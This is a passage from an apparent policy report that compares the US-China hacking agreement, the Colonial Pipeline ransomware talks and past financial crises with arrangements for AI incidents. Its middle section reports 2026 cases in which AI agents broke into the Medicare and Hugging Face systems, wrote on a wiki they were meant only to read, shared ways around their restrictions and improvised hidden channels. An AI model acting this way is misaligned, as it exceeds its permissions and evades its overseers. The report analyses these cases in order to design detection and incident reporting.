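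The targets give mixed evidence about why intrusions fell. FireEye saw fewer intrusions in 25 other countries as well as in the United States. This suggests a cause inside China, since American sanctions gave Chinese hackers little reason to spare firms in India or Switzerland. But the Russian security firm Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries had nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016, and Segal and Laskai say that attacks also increased in Southeast Asia. Chinese hackers were evidently still active, and some may have moved away from the countries that were threatening China.

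The clearest sign that diplomacy mattered is that the hacking dropped further just before Xi's visit. FireEye thought somebody might have arranged the drop to avoid embarrassing him. If so, Beijing could reduce the hacking when it had a diplomatic reason to.

Diplomacy therefore probably helped keep the hacking down after September 2015, but contributed little to the first year of the decline. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said in 2018 that the agreement had had "a marked effect" on Chinese behaviour, according to The Hill's *NSA official*. This is fairly good evidence, because he was accusing China of breaking the agreement at the time and had no obvious reason to flatter China. Christopher Painter, a former top cyber official at the State Department, also told Inside Cybersecurity that the agreement had changed China's behaviour, but he was defending his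 own department's work.

The agreement also led to more contact and to similar promises elsewhere. American and Chinese officials met in December 2015 and June 2016, and in August 2016 China's public security ministry said the hotline was working. China made such promises to Britain, Australia and Canada, and the G20 countries endorsed the same rule in November 2015. These promises gave other governments a standard to hold China to, but no new way to detect violations.

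### Why the intrusions came back

The Council on Foreign Relations notes that security companies reported new attacks on pharmaceutical firms three weeks after the agreement. A few early attacks might have been left over from earlier operations, or been work that Beijing did not control. But by 2018, several large security companies were reporting that Chinese hacking of American businesses had revived. In November 2017, American prosecutors had charged three employees of the Chinese security firm Boyusec with hacking the financial company Moody's Analytics, the engineering group Siemens and the satellite navigation firm Trimble. A year after those charges, Joyce said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement.

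Segal and Laskai offer two explanations, and both follow from the inequality. One is that Beijing may have intended all along to move the work from the army's easily detected hackers to more skilled ones in the Ministry of State Security. That would have lowered *q*, because the United States would catch fewer of them. The change of staff would then explain part of the drop after the agreement.

Their other explanation is the trade war. The Trump administration was imposing tariffs on Chinese exports and restricting Chinese technology companies for reasons that went well beyond hacking. Beijing might have concluded that it would suffer most of *S* whether or not it kept its promise. Under this explanation, the agreement deserves more credit, because Beijing had been holding back while it still had something to lose.

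The United States gave up very little for the agreement. It could still impose sanctions, and it had gained a promise it could accuse China of breaking. Even a few years of reduced theft could have been worth the effort. But the agreement broke down as relations between the two countries worsened more widely, and an AI agreement between them would face the same problem.

### Colonial Pipeline and the talks with Russia

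On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the American East Coast, found ransomware on its office computers. Criminals using software from the DarkSide gang had got in through an old remote-access account. The company chose to shut down the pipeline to keep the infection from spreading to the equipment that ran it. Drivers queued for petrol, and many filling stations ran out.

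Colonial quickly paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, worth about $4.4 million. The decryption tool it received was so slow that the company relied largely on its own backups. It restarted the pipeline on 12 May. In June the FBI recovered 63.7 of the bitcoin, by then worth about $2.3 million. No foreign government helped restore the pipeline or recover the ransom.

President Joe Biden said that there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that the criminals were in Russia and Moscow had "some responsibility to deal with this". He met President Vladimir Putin in Geneva on 16 June and gave him a list of 16 critical sectors, including energy and water, that should be off limits to attack. Biden told reporters that he had also asked Putin how he would feel if ransomware hit the pipelines from Russia's oil fields. The two presidents agreed that experts would discuss the details.

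Attacks continued as the experts began their work. On 2 July another gang with Russian-speaking members, REvil, attacked customers of the software firm Kaseya and affected up to 1,500 businesses. Biden phoned Putin a week later and said afterwards that the United States would take "any necessary action" if Russia did not act. REvil's websites disappeared on 13 July, but nobody has established why. They returned in September and went down again in October because, according to Reuters, the United States and partner countries had hacked the gang.

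American officials meanwhile gave the Russians information about individual suspects. On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had raided 25 addresses and detained 14 people connected with REvil. It had seized more than 426 million roubles, along with foreign currency and 20 expensive cars. An American official said that one of the detainees was responsible for the Colonial attack.

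Contact between the two governments probably led to these arrests. The FSB said it had acted at the request of the United States, and Russia had rarely arrested hackers whose victims were abroad. But by January Russia had more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine, and some analysts thought Moscow was showing Washington what cooperation it might lose by opposing Russia. If so, the United States had identified the suspects, but Russia chose when to arrest them because of the coming war.

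Russia invaded Ukraine 41 days after the arrests. In April a Russian official said that Washington had closed the channel. By then the United States had imposed heavy sanctions over the war, so it had little left to threaten Russia with over ransomware, and Russia had little reason to cooperate.

Russian courts convicted eight of the suspects, mainly of offences involving stolen payment cards. Four received sentences of four and a half to six years in 2024. The other four received five years in 2025 but were released because of the time they had already spent in custody. The United States achieved more through an extradition treaty with Poland, a friendly government, than through months of talks with Russia. Poland arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, the Ukrainian who carried out the Kaseya attack, in October 2021 and extradited him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to more than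 13 years and ordered him to pay $16 million.

### Whether ransomware attacks fell

If the talks with Russia had worked, ransomware should have declined after the summer of 2021. The table compares the complaints victims made to the FBI with worldwide ransom payments as estimated by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency.

| Year | Ransomware complaints to the FBI | Estimated payments worldwide |
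|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2,474 | $0.9 billion |
| 2021 | 3,729 | $1.0 billion |
| 2022 | 2,385 | $0.6 billion |
| 2023 | 2,825 | $1.25 billion |
| 2024 | 3,156 | $0.8 billion |

Both figures fell by more than a third in 2022, but the talks collapsed early that year, so other explanations fit better. The war divided gangs that had Russian and Ukrainian members. In May, Joyce suggested that sanctions had made it harder for criminals to move money and rent servers. Some victims were also afraid to pay a gang that might be under sanctions. From July, the FBI had access to Hive's network and gave victims decryption keys.

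Ransomware complaints from the critical sectors on Biden's list provide a more direct test. The FBI started counting them separately in June 2021, the month of the summit, and received 649 by the end of the year, or about 93 a month. The rate fell to about 73 a month in 2022 and then rose to about 99 in 2023, so gangs clearly did not treat the sectors as off limits. No attack since the one on Colonial has caused fuel shortages on the same scale. That could be because gangs avoided the most provocative targets, or equally because pipeline companies improved their security under the rules that American regulators imposed within weeks of the attack.

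All these numbers are incomplete. When the FBI got into Hive's network, it found that only about a fifth of the gang's victims had reported the crime. A rise in complaints may partly reflect more reporting, and payments can fall because victims refuse to pay while attacks continue. A very large effect from the talks would probably show up in the data, but a small one could easily be missed.

### When incidents repeat faster than governments talk

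Russia made its arrests eight months after the Colonial attack. If *r* incidents happen each month and a remedy takes *L* months, about *r* × *L* more incidents will happen before the remedy arrives. With two incidents a month and an eight-month delay, that is 16. If the rate rose steadily from two to four a month in that time, the total would be 24.

Despite this serious objection to relying on talks, a slow agreement can still prevent later incidents. One that halved a rate of two a month would prevent 24 incidents over two years, more than the 16 that happened during the negotiations. But it would have to last those two years, and the cooperation with Russia lasted only six weeks after the arrests.

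Fast technical fixes leave less for an agreement to prevent. Suppose companies quickly cut incidents by three-quarters, from two a month to one every two months. Four incidents would then happen during the eight months of talks, and an agreement that halved the remaining rate would prevent six over two years, compared with 24 without the fixes.

The AI incidents of 2026 came at roughly the rate in this example. OpenAI's agents caused three known incidents that began between May and mid-July.

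| Began | What the agents did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| May | Wrote on a dormant German-language programming wiki | The agents' runs ended |
| 19 June | Broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | The agent left before anyone noticed |
| 11 July | Broke into Hugging Face's internal systems | Hugging Face responded, and OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July |

In the wiki incident, agents doing timed research tasks were supposed only to read the web. Simon describes how they used an old feature of the wiki to write on it as well. They made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names they chose themselves, and shared answers and ways around their restrictions. People had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous ten years.

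The three break-ins by Anthropic's models would bring the total to six and the rate close to two a month, depending on when each one happened.

Only one of OpenAI's three cases, the Hugging Face breach, clearly ended because companies acted. Faster detection would have helped more than faster diplomacy in all three, because a company can halt its own test without asking a government.

OpenAI's agents also repeated themselves within about two months, improvising a way to communicate on the wiki in May and another through a shared store of software packages in July. Governments could not have negotiated a remedy in that time. OpenAI might have prevented the second case if it had noticed the first and understood what it meant. Even the new US-China incident channel would not by itself prevent a repeat.

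Company action is also limited, because OpenAI can't change how its competitors test their agents. An agreement could help if the companies' governments were willing to impose the same precautions on all of them. The 2015 promise would be a poor model because it prohibited theft that a government conducted or knowingly supported, which doesn't cover accidents. The less famous promise, to respond when the other side reports malicious activity coming from one's territory, would be more useful if it also covered unintended activity.

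Such an agreement would also need a limit that the other side can verify. A victim can see that an agent has broken into its server, but not whether a foreign company has isolated its next test from the internet. If governments promised only that their companies would be careful, the other side would not learn that the promise had failed until the next break-in. It could check sooner if companies had to report escaped agents within days and let outside inspectors examine how they run their tests.

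## Financial crises: emergency action and later settlement compared

Financial crises are a useful comparison because they can cross borders within hours, while the arguments over who should bear the losses may last for years. Historians can also check what contact between governments achieved during a crisis and afterwards, because central banks and finance ministries eventually open their archives, whereas officials who deal with hackers keep most of their conversations secret.

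Many financial crises begin with a bank run, in which depositors all try to withdraw their money at once. A bank lends out most of what it takes in, so it can't pay everybody on the same day, even if its loans are good. Anyone who expects others to withdraw has a reason to withdraw first. The acute phase usually ends when somebody with enough money convinces depositors that they will be paid.

| Crisis | Emergency action | Later settlement |
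|---|---|---|
| Central Europe, 1931 | The Bank of England lends to Austria within hours of a French ultimatum | Governments in effect end German reparations about 13 months later |
| Herstatt, 1974 | New York banks change their payment rules after five days | Banks open a safer settlement system after 28 years |
| Mexico, 1982 | The US government finds $2 billion over a weekend | The US government proposes debt reduction after six and a half years |
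| Global crisis, 2008 | The US central bank expands its dollar loans abroad within three days of the Lehman Brothers failure | Leaders meet after two months and endorse new bank rules after two years |
| Icesave, 2008 | Britain freezes an Icelandic bank's assets the day after it fails | A court rules on the dispute after more than four years |

### Central Europe, 1931

On 8 May 1931 the Creditanstalt, by far the largest bank in Austria, told the Austrian government that it had lost almost 140 million schillings, most of its capital. The government announced a rescue three days later, but depositors withdrew a quarter of their money within four days and half within two weeks. *The Austrian banking crisis of 1931* finds that the bank had been insolvent as early as 1925, because it had absorbed other failing banks and lent to industrial firms that did badly.

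Austria was on the gold standard, so its central bank promised to exchange schillings for gold or foreign currency at a fixed rate. The central bank could print schillings to save the Creditanstalt, but people could then swap them for dollars or pounds, which it could not print, so it had to borrow abroad. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks that had opened in Basel the year before, arranged a loan of 100 million schillings, about $14 million. Austria had used it up by early June, according to EBSCO's *Credit-Anstalt Bank of Austria Fails*.

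France could have supplied the next loan, but it was quarrelling with Austria over a customs union that Austria and Germany had announced plans for in March. France saw the union as a step towards the merger that the peace treaties prohibited. On 16 June, the French envoy in Vienna gave the government until eight that evening to renounce the customs union and put its finances under League of Nations control, according to Gil Aguado's *The Creditanstalt Crisis of 1931 and the Failure of the Austro-German Customs Union Project* (2001). Otherwise France would not provide the money, and Austria's banks would have to stop paying out. The Austrians refused, and the Bank of England lent them the money instead that day, about £4.5 million according to the Otago Daily Times' *Austrian Finances* (1931).

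Gil Aguado also argues that France worsened the run to make Austria dependent on French help. Two banks in Vienna with French connections withdrew large amounts of foreign currency, although they owed little abroad or could evidently spare the money. His main witness is Francis Rodd, the BIS representative in Vienna, who could see the withdrawals but had to infer the motive.

The British loan kept Austria's banks open but did not free Austria from French pressure. Austria's leaders had privately given up on the customs union before the ultimatum arrived, and they renounced it publicly in September. The emergency action worked partly because the Bank of England made the loan without consulting the British Foreign Office, which supported France on the customs union and complained about not being consulted.

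The crisis in Germany was larger and did far more damage.

| Date in 1931 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March | Germany and Austria announce the customs union |
| 11 May | Austria announces the rescue of the Creditanstalt |
| 6 June | The German government cuts its budget by decree and declares that Germany can bear no more reparations |
| 20 June | US President Herbert Hoover proposes a one-year moratorium on debts between governments |
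| 6 July | France accepts, with conditions |
| 13 July | Danatbank, one of the largest German banks, collapses |
| 14 and 15 July | The German government closes all banks |

Germany owed reparations for the First World War to France, Britain and other countries, which in turn owed war debts to the United States. Under Hoover's plan, nobody would pay for a year. The plan needed the agreement of France, which received the largest share of the reparations and held out for 15 days, by Time's count.

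The Young Plan, the reparations agreement then in force, separated payments Germany could postpone from those it always had to make. France feared that if Germany skipped the second kind even once, it would never resume them. In early July, Edge, the American ambassador in Paris, cabled home a draft compromise. Germany would pay 612 million marks as usual, and the BIS would lend the French share straight back by buying German railway bonds. Germany would repay its postponed debts over 12 years. France also wanted German firms to fulfil existing contracts to deliver goods, and assurances about how Germany would spend the money it saved. The negotiators left these points to later talks. The Evening Post's *Terms of Agreement* (1931) reports that France kept the right to demand a guarantee that the savings would go to economic needs.

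American officials thought the bargaining was doing damage as it went on. In late June, the US State Department telegraphed its embassy in Paris that time was "of supreme importance". The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, had gained foreign currency after Hoover's announcement but had now lost some on two successive days, which the department blamed on "France's attitude". The department also estimated that France would give up little more than $10 million net, although the public discussion was about $110 million.

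### Whether the French delay deepened the crisis

Ferguson and Temin (2001), in *Made in Germany*, argue mainly from the timing of the German crisis that German politicians caused it. They disagree with the economic historian Barry Eichengreen, who thinks that "the failure of international cooperation was the key" to Germany's departure from the gold standard. German shares and bonds had begun to fall after April, before news of the Creditanstalt arrived, and in early May German investors refused to buy a bond issue for the post office. The run on the Reichsbank began around 25 May, as rumours spread that Germany would stop paying reparations, and grew after the decree of 6 June. It paused on 16 June, the day the parties in the German parliament decided not to overturn the budget. Other historians credit the Bank of England's loan to Austria that day, but Ferguson and Temin point out that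 a loan to Austria would hardly have reassured savers at local German banks.

Their figures for bank deposits support part of this argument. Time deposits at the big German banks fell from 4.6 billion marks at the end of May to 3.5 billion at the end of June and 2.4 billion at the end of July. Half of the fall had happened by 30 June, and France began to hold up Hoover's plan only on 21 June.

The banks also had their own problems. Danatbank had lent heavily to Nordwolle, a textile company whose huge losses began to emerge soon after 16 June. Schnabel (2004), in *The German Twin Crisis of 1931*, finds two independent causes of the crisis: political shocks that started a run on the currency, and reckless lending by banks that considered themselves too big to fail.

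No agreement with France could have recovered the money Nordwolle had lost, but a quicker one might have left the Reichsbank with more reserves to lend to Danatbank in July. The best evidence for this is the State Department's observation that the Reichsbank's reserve losses resumed when France objected. However, the department's officials were trying to put pressure on France, and rumours about Nordwolle were spreading in the same weeks. The delay probably made the crisis somewhat worse, but Danatbank might well have failed anyway.

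Central bankers also tried to help directly, but politics limited what they could do. *There Will Be the Devil to Pay*, a history of the central bankers of 1931, reports that the central banks of Britain, France and the United States joined the BIS in lending the Reichsbank $100 million in June. It also says that the Reichsbank's president, Hans Luther, then went to London and Paris to ask for a much larger loan and came back without one. Ministers from seven countries met in London from 20 July, a week after the banks had closed. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Financial Aid for Germany* (1931), the British had called the conference just to approve the changes to reparations under Hoover's plan, but the banking crisis had overtaken it. The ministers offered no new loan and asked foreign banks to leave their existing credits in Germany.

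Foreign policy plays a large part even in the domestic explanation. Ferguson and Temin think France might have financed Germany in the spring of 1931 if the customs union had not destroyed French goodwill. On this account, Germany lost French cooperation in March, well before the French delay of June and July.

The US State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, 1931* (1946) records that experts met in London until 11 August to work out the details of the moratorium, and that another committee met in Basel in December. In July 1932 governments meeting in Lausanne agreed to cancel nearly all remaining reparations. This required an agreement between states, because Germany could have defaulted alone but could not have cancelled its own debt. The cancellation came too late to help the German government that had asked for it. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning had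 lost office in May, and three weeks after the agreement the Nazis became the largest party in parliament.

### Herstatt, 1974

At 3.30pm on 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Herstatt, a bank in Cologne that had lost heavily by speculating in currencies. It was only the country's 35th largest bank. German banks had finished making their payments for the day, but it was 10.30am in New York, where Herstatt still owed its trading partners dollars.

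Suppose a bank had agreed to give Herstatt 25 million marks for $10 million, both due on 26 June. The bank paid the marks in Frankfurt that morning and expected the dollars in New York that afternoon. Before the dollars arrived, Herstatt's American bank stopped all payments from Herstatt's account. The first bank lost $10 million, minus whatever it might recover in the bankruptcy.

If Herstatt had closed the evening before, the same bank would have kept its 25 million marks and had to buy its dollars elsewhere, perhaps at a worse rate. If the dollar had risen 2 percent against the mark, this would have cost an extra 500,000 marks, or about $200,000. The gap between the two payments therefore made the possible loss about 50 times as large. Bankers call this danger settlement risk, or Herstatt risk.

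Other banks saw that the same could happen to them. *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* (Norman, 2015) describes how banks in New York refused to send money out until enough had come in, so on two or three days the clearing of payments dragged on until one in the morning. On 1 July the New York clearing house, the private body through which the banks settled with each other, let its members take back a payment the next morning. This got money moving again in New York but left banks abroad unsure whether the dollars they had received were theirs to keep.

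Some continental banks responded by making their own sterling payments conditional, which London's banks refused to accept. On 16 July the chairman of the London banks' committee asked New York to drop the new rule, and his Dutch counterpart made a similar request a week later. The investment bank Schroders told the Bank of England that arranging to borrow money for six months now took half a day instead of five minutes. New York banks had been recalling only two or three payments a day, so uncertainty about the rule did more harm than the recalls.

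A call from the German regulators to the New York authorities before the closure could have reduced the damage. The regulators could have waited until New York's banks had also closed for the day, or the two sides could have agreed on how to handle payments already under way. The regulators' decision to stop a failing bank was reasonable in Germany but did most of its damage abroad.

The lasting changes came from central banks. At the end of 1974, the governors of the main central banks created what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. In 1975 the committee agreed on how to divide responsibility for supervising a bank between its home country and the countries where it had branches. The authorities had to talk to each other because no country could settle this division alone, but they did not need a treaty. The committee's decisions still have no legal force unless countries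 adopt them at home.

Settlement risk took much longer to deal with. In 1996, central banks reported that a bank could have more than its entire capital at risk with a single trading partner, sometimes for several days, and they pressed the banks to find a solution. CLS Bank, owned by a group of large banks, opened on 9 September 2002. Both sides of a trade pay into it, and it releases the money only when both payments have arrived. Under this system, the bank in the example above would have got its 25 million marks back.

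Official pressure was needed even though banks had an obvious interest in such a system. They had lived with the risk for 28 years, because no bank could remove it alone and each one's share of the danger seemed small. Central banks also had to connect their national payment systems to CLS, which a private company couldn't have arranged by itself. Contact between authorities therefore deserves much of the credit, though it was very slow and took place between specialists. The solution is also incomplete. Central Banking's *More than $1.4tn of daily FX trades face Herstatt risk* reports a BIS finding that the risk is fully eliminated in only about a third of currency trading.

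### Mexico, 1982

On Thursday 12 August 1982 Mexico's finance minister, Jesús Silva Herzog, told the American authorities and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that his country had almost run out of foreign currency. It owed about $80 billion abroad, much of it to commercial banks. He flew to Washington, and by Sunday night the US government had promised $1 billion in advance payment for oil and another $1 billion in credit to buy American food. The talks nearly broke down when the Americans demanded a fee of about $100 million for the oil deal, but the two sides settled on half that amount. By the end of the month, central banks had agreed to lend Mexico a further $1.85 billion.

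Contact between governments clearly caused this rescue. Commercial banks had stopped lending, and no private buyer would have paid $1 billion for oil in advance over a weekend. It helped that Silva Herzog had been warning American officials for months and knew whom to call.

The rescue gave Mexico time, but the country still owed more than it could pay. It needed a debt restructuring, in which creditors agree to accept later payment, lower interest or less money. For several years, creditors agreed mainly to later payment. Governments and the IMF pressed banks to lend debtors new money to keep up their interest payments, and these loans added to the debt. In 1985 the US Treasury proposed still more lending in return for economic reforms. A new Treasury secretary, Nicholas Brady, finally proposed in March 1989 that banks forgive part of what they were owed.

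The delay protected the banks. In 1982 the nine largest American banks had lent developing countries almost three times their capital. If they had admitted at once that a third of these loans were worthless, they would have lost nearly all their capital. By 1989 they had larger reserves, and Citicorp, the most exposed, had set aside $3 billion in 1987.

Forgiving part of a debt can also benefit the creditors. Suppose a country owes 100 but can pay only 40. If it carries out painful reforms that cost it 10, it could pay 60. While it owes 100, the whole gain from reforming goes to the creditors, so it has no reason to reform and they receive 40. If they cut the debt to 45, the country can reform, pay the 45 and keep 15. After the cost of the reforms, the country gains 5, and the creditors also gain 5.

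Mexico had several hundred creditor banks, and each would do best if all the others forgave their loans and it did not. The Brady Plan dealt with this by offering banks something better in exchange. They could swap their Mexican loans for bonds with a face value 35 percent lower, swap them for bonds with the same face value and a low fixed interest rate, or keep their claims and lend more. US Treasury bonds, which Mexico bought with help from the IMF, the World Bank and Japan, guaranteed that the new bonds would eventually be repaid.

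Mexico signed its agreement in February 1990. By the spring of 1994, 18 countries had made similar deals, which forgave about $60 billion of $190 billion in debt.

No estimate isolates the economic cost of the delay. The UN's economic commission for Latin America calculated at the time that income per person in the region was nearly a tenth lower in 1990 than in 1980. Mexico's economy was hardly larger in 1988 than in 1981, although its population had grown by about 2 percent a year. Debt was only one reason, because oil prices also collapsed in 1986, American interest rates were high, and several governments had managed their economies badly.

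The evidence on the effects of debt relief is better. Arslanalp and Henry (2005), in *Is Debt Relief Efficient?*, found that stock markets in 16 countries rose by an average of 60 percent in real dollar terms in the run-up to their Brady agreements, while markets in comparable countries without agreements did not rise significantly. The creditor banks' share prices also rose, which is consistent with the example above. Investors may have been reacting partly to the reforms that accompanied the deals. Reinhart and Trebesch (2016), in *Sovereign Debt Relief and Its Aftermath*, compared a wider set of cases and found that growth improved after creditors reduced the debt itself, but generally not after they merely postponed payments or lowered the interest.

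The changes after 1989 were therefore substantial, and diplomacy helped cause them. Debtor governments had asked for relief for years, and Japan's finance minister had proposed a similar plan in 1988, which Washington rejected. But the American decision mattered most, and it came once the banks could afford the losses. Earlier talks between the same governments had mainly kept the debtors paying. If the banks' weakness was the real obstacle, more skilful diplomacy in 1984 might have achieved little unless governments had also been willing to rescue the banks.

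### Dollars for foreign banks, 2008

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Lenders became afraid to lend to any bank, including European banks that had bought American assets with dollars borrowed for a few days or weeks at a time. The European Central Bank could create unlimited euros, but these banks needed dollars.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supplied dollars through swap lines. In a swap line, one central bank lends its currency to another and holds the other's currency until the loan is repaid. Suppose a euro is worth $1.40. The European Central Bank hands over €10 billion, receives $14 billion and lends the dollars to banks in Europe. Three months later, it returns the $14 billion with interest and gets its €10 billion back, even if the euro has fallen to $1.30. The Federal Reserve therefore takes no exchange-rate risk. It also does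 not have to judge whether European commercial banks can repay, because the European Central Bank bears the loss if one of them does not.

| Date | Change | Total limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2007 | Lines for the euro area and Switzerland | $24 billion |
| 18 September 2008 | Larger lines; Japan, Britain and Canada join | $247 billion |
| 24 September 2008 | Australia, Sweden, Norway and Denmark join | $277 billion |
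| 29 September 2008 | All nine lines at least double | $620 billion |
| 13 and 14 October 2008 | No more limits for the euro area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan | None for these four |
| 28 and 29 October 2008 | New Zealand, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore join | Another $135 billion for the new members |

Foreign central banks owed the Federal Reserve about $580 billion at the peak in December 2008. They repaid all of it, and the lines closed in February 2010. The premium foreign banks paid for dollars fell after the Federal Reserve removed the limits on the lines. No domestic measure in Europe could have done the same on this scale, because only the Federal Reserve could create dollars. The Federal Reserve was also protecting the United States, since foreign banks short of dollars would otherwise have had to sell their American assets or compete for dollars in New York.

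### What the G20 summits added

The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, first met in Washington on 14 and 15 November 2008, a month after the largest swap lines became unlimited. They promised to support their economies and not to raise trade barriers. At a second summit in London in April 2009, they announced $1.1 trillion in support for the world economy, including an increase in the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion. They also set up the Financial Stability Board to coordinate regulators. In November 2010 they endorsed Basel III, the Basel Committee's rules requiring banks to hold more capital.

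In *The System Worked* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that international institutions did much better in the 2008 financial crisis than most people think. World trade and industrial output initially fell about as fast as they had after 1929, but they began recovering within a year or so, while the earlier decline lasted about three years. Governments mostly kept their markets open, and the IMF got more money to lend. Drezner thinks the institutions worked because the United States still had the power to lead and most governments still believed in an open economy.

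Eric Helleiner disputes how much of this the summits achieved. In *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014), he argues that the Federal Reserve provided the most important international support, that governments would have stimulated their economies for domestic reasons anyway, and that the Financial Stability Board had little power. The timing supports him on stimulus, since China announced its 4 trillion yuan package on 9 November, before the leaders had met. The promise on trade was also not very strict. The World Bank reported in March 2009 that 17 of the 20 members had introduced trade restrictions since making it. Chatham House adds that poorer countries had little influence on the new rules.

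Drezner's comparison with the 1930s shows that the outcome was better, but not how much of the improvement came from the G20. Central banks were no longer on the gold standard, most rich countries insured bank deposits, and the World Trade Organization already had rules against many tariffs. The summits probably had the most effect on IMF funding, which governments had to agree to provide, and on Basel III, since a country that tightened its bank rules alone might have lost business to others. Both mattered more for later crises than for the panic of 2008.

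### Icesave

Iceland had also asked the Federal Reserve for a swap line, but was refused. Its three big banks had grown to around ten times the size of its economy. One of them, Landsbanki, had attracted about 300,000 British savers and more than 100,000 Dutch ones with online accounts called Icesave. Icelandic regulators took over Landsbanki on 7 October 2008. They moved Icelandic deposits to a new bank that stayed open, but left the foreign deposits in the old one.

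That day the British finance minister, Alistair Darling, phoned his Icelandic counterpart, Árni Mathiesen, and asked whether savers would receive the compensation that Iceland's deposit guarantee scheme promised, up to €20,887 each. According to the transcript Iceland later published, Mathiesen said he hoped so but couldn't guarantee it. The next morning Darling told the BBC that Iceland did not intend to honour its obligations.

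A few hours later Britain froze Landsbanki's British assets under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act of 2001, which allows the Treasury to freeze assets when it expects foreign action to harm the British economy. The Treasury did not accuse Iceland of terrorism, but for a time its website listed Landsbanki as a sanctions target alongside al-Qaeda. Britain also took control of the British subsidiary of Kaupthing, Iceland's largest bank. The parent bank failed the next day. Icelandic ministers blamed Britain, though the bank was probably close to failure already.

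Britain and Iceland are both NATO members, and their ministers had spoken directly less than a day before the freeze. The call may have made things worse, because Mathiesen seems to have meant to express uncertainty and Darling heard a refusal. Britain had some reason to act quickly, since money could have left the country overnight. It also risked little if it was wrong, because Iceland had little ability to retaliate. A written question with a deadline of a few hours might have produced a clearer answer.

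Britain and the Netherlands paid their savers and demanded that Iceland repay the guaranteed minimum, about €4 billion, or roughly €12,000 for every Icelander. The two governments had influence at the IMF, whose $2.1 billion loan Iceland badly needed. The IMF approved the loan on 19 November, three days after Iceland had agreed to negotiate over the deposits.

Negotiators reached a deal in 2009 and a cheaper one in 2010. Iceland's president refused to sign the law for either deal, and voters rejected both in referendums. On 28 January 2013, the European Free Trade Association's court, which rules on European market law for Iceland, decided that Iceland had broken no obligation. European rules required Iceland to have a guarantee scheme but did not require the state to pay when almost the whole banking system failed and overwhelmed the scheme. Meanwhile, Landsbanki's liquidators were selling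 its assets, and by early 2016 they had repaid the British and Dutch claims on the bank.

Contact between governments did very little good here. Savers got their money back quickly because Britain and the Netherlands paid them, and those governments recovered the money mainly from the failed bank. About two years of negotiation produced two agreements, both of which Icelandic voters rejected. Either one would have made Iceland guarantee a debt that the court found it did not owe. The court helped by deciding the dispute so that neither side had to concede. It could do this only because Iceland had accepted its authority long before the crisis.

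### Where the comparison with AI fails

Emergency lending by central banks works against almost any run, because depositors who are sure of getting their money have no reason to rush to withdraw it. The Federal Reserve did not need to find out which European banks had made bad investments before it lent dollars to the European Central Bank. No comparable tool would stop an AI agent. A foreign government can send a software patch or a list of stolen passwords, but each closes only one way in, and someone must first work out what the agent is doing.

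A central bank can also count the money it has lent, hold collateral and confirm repayment. A government has much less evidence when a foreign company says it has contained its AI agents.

Central banks could also act on their own authority. During the talks of 1931, the US State Department told France that governments could not make agreements about what central banks did. The Bank of England had just acted on its own authority in Austria. AI safety institutes, by contrast, have no resources of their own that would stop an incident, and most cannot give orders to the companies whose systems cause one.

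Central bankers usually knew whom they were dealing with, too. Governors had been meeting in Basel since 1930, and the swap lines of 2008 connected institutions whose staff had worked together for decades. The heads of the Bank of England and the New York Federal Reserve still fell out in the summer of 1931 over what the crisis required, but they could reach each other by telephone. The first AI safety institutes date only from 2023, so their staff have had much less time to build such relationships.

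The best emergency tool in these cases has also never been tested between rivals. In 2008, the Federal Reserve chose 14 central banks to receive its dollars, and those of China and Russia were not among them.

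## What has to be in place before the incident

Talks after an AI incident can take months, but they depend on arrangements that governments make beforehand. If a company deletes a log in the first week, no one can hand it over later, and an official who learns of the incident from the news has nothing to tell a foreign government.

Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a server abroad. The developer has to notice the break-in, save the records and tell its own government. Officials must decide that the incident is serious enough to pass on, and somebody must have the authority to release the details. Finally, a person in the other country has to read the message and know who needs it. If we count these as five steps, and each works four times out of five independently of the others, the warning gets through only about a third of the time. A perfect hotline would fix the last step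 and raise that to about 41 percent.

The last step was one of the steps that failed in Australia, where OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach arrived in an inbox for public tips. It is easier to overlook the need to decide who can release sensitive logs. If nobody has decided this in advance, lawyers will have to work it out while the injured government waits.

### The US-China incident channel

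When President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit.

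The White House fact sheet of 25 September lists two separate commitments: a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. "SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

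The two names are harmless, but the missing details could cause harm. Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The governments had agreed to create a channel but did not yet have a working one.

Specialists disagreed about what it would be for. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese statistics portal instead of Medicare's, Triolo's threshold would have required a warning but Chan's would not.

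The two sides planned to talk again around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. Expectations were low. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Other experts told VOA that exchanging information about recent incidents and safety practices would be enough to count as a success.

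### What the governments would have to know first

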